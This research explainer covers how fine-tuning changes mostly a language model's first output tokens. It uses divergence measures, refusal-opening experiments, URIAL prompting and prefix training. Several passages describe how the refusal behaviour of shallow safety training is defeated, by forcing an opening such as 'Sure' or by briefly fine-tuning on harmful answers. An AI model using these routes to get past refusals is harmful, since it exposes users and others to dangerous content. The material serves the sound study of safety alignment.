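# Why fine-tuning mainly changes a language model's first output tokens, and what that means for its behaviour

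## What does fine-tuning change, and how is the change measured token by token?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict general text. Developers use it to turn such a model into a chat assistant, and often fine-tune the assistant again to specialise it or to make it decline dangerous requests. The base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under discussion. When researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), they often find that the two models' predictions differ most over the first few tokens of a response and much less after that.

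The pattern matters for safety because, if training mostly teaches a model to begin with "I cannot", a user who gets the model past those two words may meet little resistance afterwards. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that this explains why several known ways of defeating refusals work. The pattern is also relevant to an older dispute about whether fine-tuning teaches a model much or mainly selects among things it could already do.

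### How a model writes a response

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, the software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most likely token (greedy decoding). If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

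The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of one-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers inside the network. The model uses the same weights to produce the distribution at every position, so fine-tuning could in principle change the distribution anywhere in the response, not just in the opening (the first few tokens).

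### What the training methods alter

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works from example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, the training loss is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower it. Each token of the answer contributes its own term. A token with a probability of 0.10 adds 2.3 to the loss, and the same token at 0.99 adds only 0.01. The text before each token is always the example's text, even where the model itself would have written something else.

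SFT can update every weight, but many developers leave the original weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to selected weight matrices and trains only the thin ones. The experiments in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) used rank 4, so the thin matrices are four numbers wide. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA at this rank trains about 33,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Although this limits how the weights can change, predictions can still change at any position, because every token passes through the altered matrices.

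Preference training uses judgments of whole answers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes how, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other models compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher. The language model is then trained to maximise this score minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the SFT model it started as. Where an automatic check can score the answer, as in mathematics, it can replace the reward model, and the method is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

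Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write its loss for a refusal $r$ that training should favour and a harmful answer $h$ that it should suppress:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

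Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely, and the harmful answer less likely, than under the base model. Each response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so, as Lyu and colleagues point out, the gradients of SFT and DPO both split into per-token terms. This makes it reasonable to use the same token-by-token comparison for models trained in very different ways.

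### Measuring the change at one position

Feed both models the same prompt and the same response text up to position $t$, and compare what they predict next. The standard comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the form that *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) gives for single tokens, with $v$ running over the vocabulary, it is

$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

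This per-position KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the tuned model favours tokens to which the base model gave low probability. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models generally gives a different value.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, add two simpler measures. They generate text from the tuned model with greedy decoding, then look up each chosen token in the base model's predictions. A token's base rank is its place in the base model's ranking, and its base probability is the probability the base model gives it. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3.

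What connects these single positions to the behaviour of whole responses is a chain rule. The log-ratio of two whole-response probabilities is a sum of one-token log-ratios, since each probability is a product. Averaging over responses sampled from the tuned model gives the identity that Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, prove as a lemma:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \parallel \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_{\text{tuned}}}\left[D_t\right]$$

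The divergence between whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token position, so we can calculate what share of the total comes from the first five tokens.

The chain rule also helps estimate the left-hand side, which can't be computed directly for a modern model because it sums over infinitely many possible strings. One method is to sample responses and average the log-ratio of their probabilities, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is noisy and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. They instead compute the exact divergence at each position along the sampled text, which is feasible because the vocabulary is finite, and add up the results. Both estimates are correct on average, and the variance of theirs is never higher.

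### An example with two openings

Suppose a model can open its answer to some harmful request in only two ways. The base model opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%. Tuning changes this to 1% and 99%. After "Sure" the model complies 95% of the time, after "Sorry" 5%, and tuning leaves both of these figures alone. Treating the rest of the answer as a single step, there are four possible responses:

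| Response | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure", then complies | 85.5% | 0.95% |
| "Sure", then refuses | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| "Sorry", then complies | 0.5% | 4.95% |
| "Sorry", then refuses | 9.5% | 94.05% |

Fine-tuning lowers compliance from 86% to about 6%. The divergence at the first token is $0.99 \ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 \ln(0.01/0.90)$, or about 2.2 nats. At the next step it is zero, because the two models make the same predictions after either opening. By the chain rule, the divergence between whole responses is also 2.2 nats, all from the first token. Behaviour can change greatly even when the model continues a given opening as it did before. Anyone who can force the tuned model to begin with "Sure" therefore gets compliance 95% of the time, as with the base model.

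The example also shows how much the choice of measure matters. The tuned model's most likely opening, "Sorry", has a probability of 0.10 and a rank of 2 in the base model. Lin and colleagues' scheme therefore classifies this position as only marginal, even though it accounts for the entire effect. Swapping the two models changes the KL divergence from 2.2 nats to 3.8.

Meng and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. It is symmetric, so they don't have to choose a direction, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. They keep only the most likely tokens that together reach 70% of the probability, so a token kept for one model can easily have zero probability for the other. In the example, this would leave only "Sure" for the base model and only "Sorry" for the tuned one. The KL divergence would then be infinite, while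 the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the full distributions.

Some measures cannot show how the effect of fine-tuning varies by token position. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) computes KL divergence for the first predicted token only, after rescaling the probabilities over the tuned model's top ten tokens. It rescales them because the base model assigns a lot of probability to filler such as "the". This is a sensible way to compare training datasets, but it does not measure later tokens, and the rescaling can hide a drop in the probability of filler.

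### Whose text the models are scored on

Measuring the divergence at each position requires choosing a response text to condition on. The choice doesn't matter at the first position, because both models have seen only the prompt, but it can matter a great deal after that. Suppose tuning in the example also teaches the model to recover from a bad start, so that after "Sure" it now complies only half the time. On a fixed response that begins with "Sure", the divergence at the second position is 0.83 nats. Averaged over the tuned model's own responses, it is about 0.008 nats, because the tuned model hardly ever opens with "Sure". The improvement barely shows in the average, even though it applies in exactly the situation an attacker would try to create.

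Researchers score the models on different texts. Lin and colleagues use the tuned model's greedy output, and Meng and colleagues use text sampled from the tuned model. Qi and colleagues use two kinds of text. To compare safety-trained models with their base models, they pair 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, so neither model wrote the text. To study what happens when further fine-tuning removes the safety behaviour, they use the newly tuned model's own outputs. The fixed harmful answers are the better test of whether training changed anything beyond the refusal. However, summing the per-token divergences over them no longer gives the divergence between the models' responses, because the chain rule requires text from the first model in the formula.

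*Features as Rewards* (2026) computes KL divergence separately on the base model's text and the tuned model's text, each time putting the model that wrote the text first in the formula. This is consistent with the chain rule, but the two results then differ in KL direction as well as in text, and either difference could contribute to a gap between them.

The choice of models can also affect the measured divergence. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, measures divergence on harmful and ordinary requests, but part of its analysis compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from a later release. Some of that divergence may come from differences between the releases rather than from fine-tuning.

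### What "shallow" and "prefix" mean

Per-position measurements can test for shallow adaptation, meaning a change that is large at the start of the output and small at later positions. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment when the trained behaviour is refusal. Lyu and colleagues' formal definition requires the tuned model's predictions to match the training data near the start and the base model's predictions beyond some later position. Without the first condition, a model that training had barely changed would count as perfectly shallow.

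"Shallow" can also describe where a change sits inside the network. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and training can change only a few of them. One method tested in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* tunes only the embedding, the bottom layer, which turns tokens into vectors. This change is as shallow as possible in that sense, but it acts on every token from the first to the last.

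The term "superficial" refers to the content of what alignment changes. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is that a model gains its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have meant different things by this. Some point to how few examples are enough, others to how few parameters need to change or how much prompting alone can achieve. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of what alignment adds, and that the rest includes reasoning and the integration of context.

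Fine-tuning can make superficial changes late in an answer. Lin and colleagues found that the stylistic tokens that often shift include the start of "Remember", which introduces a reminder at the end of an answer. A substantive change can also occur entirely in the first token, such as when tuning flips a model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

"Prefix" is even more ambiguous. Jurafsky and Martin use it for all the text so far. In work on refusals, a "refusal prefix" is the opening of the model's own response, and Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues, in *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization*, likewise use the word for the first $k$ tokens of a solution, for example 32. Other authors use it for the leading context, the tokens that come before the user's question, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the chat formatting. A claim about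 the opening, which the model writes, does not carry over to the leading context, which it receives, or vice versa.

A learned prefix is a set of trained vectors placed before the input to steer a model whose weights stay unchanged. The vectors need not correspond to any words. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that this method can match full fine-tuning while training about 0.1% as many parameters. The prefix works through attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes the current one. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that if the prefix takes a share $\lambda$ of the attention, every ordinary token keeps $1 - \lambda$ of its former weight. With $\lambda = 0.4$, weights of 0.5 and 0.25 become 0.3 and 0.15, so the first token still counts twice as much as the second.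 Within a single layer, a learned prefix can therefore draw attention away from the text but cannot change the relative weights of the tokens in it. It can change them across several layers, because a prefix in a lower layer alters what the higher layers receive.

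## How much more do the first tokens change than later ones?

In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of base and fine-tuned models, each model with about 7 billion weights. They paired Meta's Llama-2 with its RLHF-trained chat version and with Vicuna, an SFT model, and they paired Mistral with its SFT version, Mistral-Instruct. Across 1,000 prompts, the token that Llama-2's chat version wrote was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues call a position "shifted" when the token is outside the base model's top three. They report that 5 to 7% of positions were shifted across the three pairs, though the Llama-2 figure above works out to 7.8%.

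The shifted tokens were mostly words that frame an answer. "Thank" and "Hello" open it politely, "Here" and "including" lead into lists, and "However", "cannot" and "sorry" introduce a caution or a refusal. Words that carry knowledge mostly did not shift. In one sample answer, "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length all fell at unshifted positions. These counts somewhat overstate what the base model can do alone, because at every position it is given the text the chat model has already written. Agreement on "Chihuahua" shows that the base model can supply the word once the sentence is set up, but doesn't show that it would have produced the word without that text.

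Lin and colleagues also averaged their measures at each token position. The KL divergence between the base and chat models falls over the response. The probability that the base model gives to the chat model's tokens rises, coming close to 1 at the end, and the average rank of those tokens in the base model's predictions drops below 5 after about five tokens.

An early token is more likely to shift than a late one, but there are many more late tokens. If 7.8% of the tokens in a 300-token answer shift, that is about 23 tokens, and at least 18 of them come after the first five.

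### Divergence curves for refusals

Qi and colleagues plotted the KL divergence at each token position between two base models, Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, and their safety-trained chat versions, using the fixed harmful answers described earlier. For both families, the divergence is much higher over the first few tokens than later. Given the same 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2's chat version begins with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model begins with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. A model that almost always opens with the same one or two phrases will differ greatly from its base model in the first tokens it predicts, so the high early divergence is unsurprising.

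The pattern also appears when fine-tuning removes refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2's chat version on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers and compared the result with the original chat model. The two models again diverged most on the early tokens, and did so quickly. After six gradient steps (updates to the weights), the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Bach and colleagues studied a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. On harmful instructions, the divergence between its chat and base versions starts at about 1.8 and falls to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. The remaining divergence is not negligible. If the unit is nats, raising a single token's probability from 10% to 50% would produce roughly the same amount.

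Qi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their curves, that most of the models' KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens. A high peak isn't enough to show this, because small changes to many later tokens can add up to more. They quote a refusal that is 325 tokens long. If the divergence over such a response fell evenly from 1.8 to 0.5 over the first 20 tokens, those tokens would contribute about 23 to the total. The other 305 would contribute about 150 if the divergence stayed at 0.5, and about 30 even if it were only 0.1. We can't tell which case holds from Bach and colleagues' curve, which stops at 20 tokens, or from Qi and colleagues' curves, because the chain rule doesn't apply to fixed answers. There is good evidence that each early token changes more than each later one, but much weaker evidence that most of the total change happens early.

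In the comparison mentioned earlier between a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 chat model, Bach and colleagues used both harmful requests and ordinary instructions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. The divergence fell along the response for both. Only the harmful requests came with response openings designed to get past refusals, so any difference in divergence between the two sets could come from the openings as well as the requests.

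The same comparison includes a count of the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. This count declines much less, from 45 to 35 on harmful requests and from 30 to 25 on ordinary ones. One reason may be that the count gives a tiny difference in probability the same weight as a huge one. The smaller decline suggests that small disagreements persist well after the large ones have gone.

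### How tuning narrows the range of continuations

KL divergence doesn't show whether tuning has left the model with fewer options. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this directly. They start from entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and $\ln n$ when it has $n$ equally likely choices. For a response of length $N$ to a prompt $x$, with total entropy $H$, they define the branching factor as

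$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

A branching factor of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

One study sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing, keeping only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. Tuned models had branching factors (roughly, the number of plausible next tokens) two to five times lower overall. At the start of the response the gap could reach a factor of ten, from about 12 in the base model to 1.2 in the tuned one.

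Some of that early gap may come from prompt formatting rather than training. Yang and colleagues put the tuned models' prompts in each model's official chat format, which signals that an answer comes next. A base model given a plain prompt may split its probability between answering it, continuing it and adding another question.

The gap also depends on the task and the sampling settings. On science and engineering questions, with a lower temperature (which favours likely tokens more strongly), the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its chat version, so tuning reduced the model's options only slightly.

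Yang and colleagues used OLMo-2, a model family whose developers release intermediate versions, to see which stage of training is responsible. On story writing, SFT cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-weight model by 42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO. In the 13-billion-weight model, DPO cut it more, by 25.6% against 14.9% for SFT. In a separate set of publicly released models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and then either DPO or PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, lowered it to 2.17. These are averages over whole responses, so we can't tell from them whether one stage acts nearer the start than another.

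### Ordinary tasks, adapters and newer models

Outside refusals, most of the position-by-position evidence concerns general chat training, with much less on models tuned for one narrow job. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2's chat version to write database queries and to summarise dialogues, and found much larger gradients at the first few tokens than at later ones. This evidence is indirect, because the size of a gradient indicates how strongly a position affects the weights when training begins, not how much its predictions have changed by the end. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhang and Wu, who found that fine-tuning adapts a model to new topics and styles mainly at the beginning of a text.

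Two later works repeat Lin and colleagues' token count but don't report where the shifts occur. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which trains models to reason with the help of code, reports that 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% shifted after SFT, close to the 2023 figures. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same question against each other, 95.1% were unshifted and only 0.2% shifted. The amount of change evidently depends a lot on the training method. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the count to models after further training in specialised domains, including mathematics.

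There is almost no evidence on how much more adapters change the first tokens than later ones. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models with rank-32 LoRA to find out how much of their safety training it would undo. They tested how often the models still refused, but published no divergence curve for them. It is still unknown whether LoRA produces the same early peak as full fine-tuning, which matters in practice because so many developers use LoRA.

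Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026 are also few, and they tend to cover only the start or the end of the response, or to use a coarse scale. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) studies the first token of answers to school mathematics problems. The base version of Gemma4-31B spreads its probability over several first tokens, while the instruction-tuned version puts nearly all of it on one. Forcing the tuned model to start with a different token barely affected how often it got the answer right, so a large change at the first position can make little difference to the substance of the answer.

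*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) covers much longer responses, of up to 16,384 tokens. It studies distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. The teacher was Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3-8B, and the students were base models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights. The divergence was greatest in the earlier parts of the response for both students and at each of three points during training. But the measurements group tokens into blocks of 256, so "earlier" could mean hundreds of tokens, and a peak confined to the first five wouldn't show up separately. For RLVR, *Sparse but Critical* also found a higher average divergence at the start, with a small rise at the end and wide variation between responses.

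None of this covers the strongest current models. The comparison needs next-token probabilities from both the base model and the fine-tuned one, and outsiders can't get them when a developer keeps the base model private.

### Would later tokens agree anyway?

All of these curves could also fall because text becomes easier to predict as it accumulates. By the fiftieth token of an answer, the topic, format and sentence structure narrow what can come next, so any two competent models may agree on the next token, whatever their training. The divergence would then shrink over the response even if fine-tuning pushed equally hard on every token.

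A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and tuning multiplies the odds of one of them by ten. Apply exactly the same push at an open position, where that token starts with a probability of 10%, and at a predictable one, where it starts with 0.1%:

| | Open position | Predictable position |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before tuning | 10% | 0.1% |
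| Probability after tuning | 52.6% | 1.0% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.57 | 0.014 |
| KL divergence divided by the two entropies' sum | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The divergence is about 40 times smaller at the predictable position, although the push was identical.

Later text is more predictable. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to each successive token. Even without fine-tuning, the probability rises sharply after the first few positions and then levels off, for both kinds of answer. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) finds that a base model and its instruction-tuned version choose different tokens less often as the response goes on, and attributes this to the longer context making later tokens more predictable. Lin and colleagues' base-model probabilities,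 which come close to 1 by the end, fit this explanation.

In the best experiment on this, Yang and colleagues tested why the branching factor declines along a response in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a string of random tokens. They replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's response with random ones and let the same model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base and tuned models, although the result for one tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was hard to interpret because its branching factor was so low throughout. The decline therefore comes largely from models continuing their own text. Tuning lowers the branching factor along the whole response and makes its early decline steeper.

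That experiment controls for predictability in the branching factor, but not in the divergence between two models. The direct test would be to plot the divergence between two unrelated base models on the same text and see how much of the decline remains. None of the curves from Lin, Qi or Bach and their colleagues includes this baseline. The early concentration also appears in the distillation measurements, where the smaller student differs from its teacher in size as well as in fine-tuning. This hints that predictability contributes to the decline, but the teacher is a post-trained model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of predictability from that of fine-tuning.

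Another approach is to adjust for entropy. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) divides the KL divergence at each position by the sum of the two models' entropies, as in the last row of the table. In the two-token example, this shrinks the gap between the positions from about 40-fold to less than threefold. The paper uses the measure to find single tokens on which two models disagree, not to plot a curve by position. Its examples are formatting choices after the opening, such as whether to start a heading. Applying the same adjustment to Qi and colleagues' data would be easy and informative.

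However, predictability explains only why later divergences are small, not why the first one is large. At the first token, neither model has any response text to condition on, and the tuned model's probabilities are already far more concentrated than the base model's. Models also have room to differ on later tokens. In Lyu and colleagues' measurements, the base models' probabilities level off at around 0.5, which leaves substantial probability for other tokens.

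Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2's chat version further on examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer already under way. They compared this second model with the base model on the same harmful answers as before, and the divergence at later tokens was much higher. The text was equally predictable to the base model in both comparisons, so predictability was not what kept the original chat model close to it. The low divergence later in harmful answers therefore largely reflects what the original safety training left unchanged. No equivalent experiment exists for ordinary answers, where predictability could account for a good part of the decline in divergence.

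## Can the opening words alone produce the fine-tuned behaviour?

Per-position measurements show where two models' predictions differ, but a large difference at the opening may not cause the change in behaviour. Researchers can test whether it does by writing the opening themselves and having a model without the fine-tuning continue from it.

Qi and colleagues did this with refusals. They took the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, began each answer to their 330 harmful instructions with a refusing phrase, and had GPT-4 judge whether the completed answers were harmful. These are the shares that were:

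| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers 0% of the time (Llama) and 2.1% of the time (Gemma). The five-word opening therefore brought untuned Gemma's rate slightly below that of its safety-trained version, and brought untuned Llama's most of the way down. Qi and colleagues attribute this to base models learning in pre-training that a refusal is naturally followed by no help. The shorter phrases probably work less well because they allow more continuations. "I apologize" can continue "for the delay, here are the steps", but adding "but I cannot" makes that unlikely.

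The experiment doesn't test when a model refuses, because Qi and colleagues supplied the opening every time and used only harmful instructions. A base model forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" would presumably refuse a request for a cake recipe too. Safety training has to teach a model to produce the refusing opening for harmful requests but not for others, and the experiment doesn't measure how hard that is to learn.

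The score also measures only whether an answer is harmful, so a rambling or irrelevant one counts as safe. Lin and colleagues note that untuned models often repeat the question or make up further ones. Some of the 31% of untuned Llama's answers that were harmless when no opening was supplied may have been failures of this kind. Still, the drop in harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% is too large to dismiss, and it means training could remove nearly all the harmful answers on this test by changing only the first few predictions.

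### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Openings also work on ordinary questions. Lin and colleagues report that an untuned Llama-2 answers fluently when given only "Thank you for asking! The" as the start of its answer. They took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had proposed in *LIMA* a few months earlier.

If a model's abilities come from pre-training and alignment only adds a format, a small number of examples should be enough to teach that format. Zhou and colleagues made a model called LIMA by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or edited the other 250 themselves. On 300 prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%,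 and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

This was strong evidence in 2023 that alignment needs little data. It is weaker evidence about openings, because the training loss covered every token of the examples. Still, many of the hand-written answers open by acknowledging the question before answering it, and preliminary experiments suggested that this consistent format improved performance.

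Preference comparisons are also a poor test of the claim about abilities. People and models both reward good style, so a model can win a comparison while lacking an ability that further training would have improved. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) shows this with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned on the LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's responses to the mathematics test questions more often, even though many of them were wrong.

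### Prompting in place of training

Lin and colleagues reasoned that if fine-tuning only selects a format, a prompt might select it just as well, with no change to the weights. Their method, URIAL, places the same 1,011 tokens before every question: a system prompt and three example questions with answers. Each example answer starts by affirming the question, then gives details, usually as a list, and ends with a summary.

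URIAL tests whether a base model needs new weights at all to behave like an assistant. It puts three examples of how to begin in the leading context, but the untuned model still writes its own first words, so URIAL isn't strictly a test of the opening.

Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5, with ChatGPT scoring the safety questions. Untuned Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, ahead of the official Mistral-Instruct at 4.44. Untuned Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for its chat version. The smaller Llama-2-7B rose from 2.90 with a bare question template to 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its chat version's 4.47. Plainly written examples without the system prompt raised it only to 3.18, which suggests that much of the gain came from style. Lin and colleagues warned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

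The limits became clearer when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10:

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
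| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the tuned model on the first turn only for Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their original tests. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned model's first-turn score rose by 1.59 points, while the URIAL score rose by just 0.10. Either the newer fine-tuning added something that three examples can't convey, or it brought out abilities in the newer base model that the prompt doesn't. Either way, the match that Lin and colleagues found looks specific to the models of 2023.

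The second-turn scores are low partly because the prompt contains only single-turn examples. When Zhao and colleagues extended these to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73. Adding more high-quality examples also helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30. They also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. First-turn scores were almost identical when the examples were good, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn.

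Another of their results suggests that URIAL's prompt helped less than it first seemed to. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty. With the same settings and no examples, untuned Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. The base model could already follow instructions fairly well, as long as the software didn't sample unlikely tokens. The tuned model scored about the same under every setting. Fine-tuning therefore helps partly by making the model reliable across decoding settings, which a test with only greedy decoding can't show.

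### Training on the first tokens of a solution

Prompting can fall short for reasons unrelated to openings. A more direct test is to train a model only on the openings of responses and measure how much of the benefit of ordinary training it gains. Several groups have done this since 2025, nearly always on mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically.

In *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a method they call unsupervised prefix fine-tuning. A model writes the beginning of one solution to each question, and they apply the SFT loss to those tokens without checking whether the solution would have been correct. They use 8 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 32 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 128 for a DeepSeek model that writes long chains of reasoning. They compare the method with SFT on whole unchecked solutions and with rejection sampling,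 which draws 16 solutions per question and trains on a correct one.

Prefix fine-tuning on 12,000 questions raised the Llama model's average over four benchmarks from 36.2% to 38.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on whole solutions gave 36.0%, and rejection sampling gave 38.5%. For the Qwen model, prefix fine-tuning matched rejection sampling while generating about 1% as many tokens to train on. With 100,000 harder questions, the Qwen model reached 54.5%, up from 51.4%.

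These gains are small, and some are based on very few questions. In that last run, the score on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 16.7% to 26.6%. The model solved three more problems, which account for about four fifths of the rise in the average.

The method also trains on some full solutions. Ji and colleagues found that mixing these in generally improved accuracy, so they use them for 10% of the questions, or 30% with their smallest dataset. In the 100,000-question Qwen run, the average training example was 68 tokens long. The 32-token openings used for the other 90% of questions account for at most 29 of those tokens, so more than half of the training tokens came from full solutions. All three models had already been through instruction tuning or distillation, so the experiment doesn't show that training on a few tokens can teach a raw base model to reason.

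It's also not obvious why the method works. Ji and colleagues took correct and incorrect solutions to the same questions, cut them off early, and had the model finish each one 32 times. The Qwen model succeeded 85.7% of the time from the first four tokens of a correct solution and 86.1% from the first four of an incorrect one, so openings of that length were about equally good. Training on unchecked openings also doesn't show the model which ones lead to right answers, so the gain can't come from learning to prefer those. Ji and colleagues suggest that a short opening represents the many solutions that share it, but they leave the theory to future work.

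### Letting the original model finish

In the studies above, training on the opening could have altered the rest of the answer too, because a model uses the same weights at every position. Rocha Filho and colleagues avoid this problem with Prefix-RL, a method presented at ICLR 2026. A separate model of about 1 billion weights writes the first 32 tokens of each solution, and a much larger model writes the rest. They call the small model an adapter, but it is a whole language model, unlike LoRA's added weights. An automatic check scores the final answer, and reinforcement learning updates only the small model. Since the large model never changes, any improvement must come from the 32 tokens it receives.

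Rocha Filho and colleagues raised Qwen-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 67.4% to 74.4%. A compressed version of Llama-70B improved from 62.0% to 67.8% on the same test, and from 32.8% to 49.1% on AIME problems. Openings of roughly 8 to 32 tokens helped on all their benchmarks.

Their explanation is that the first tokens commit the model to a strategy. A solution that starts "Step 1: To find" continues as worked steps, and one that starts with a Python function definition continues as code. The large model can produce both kinds of solution, and reinforcement learning identifies which works better.

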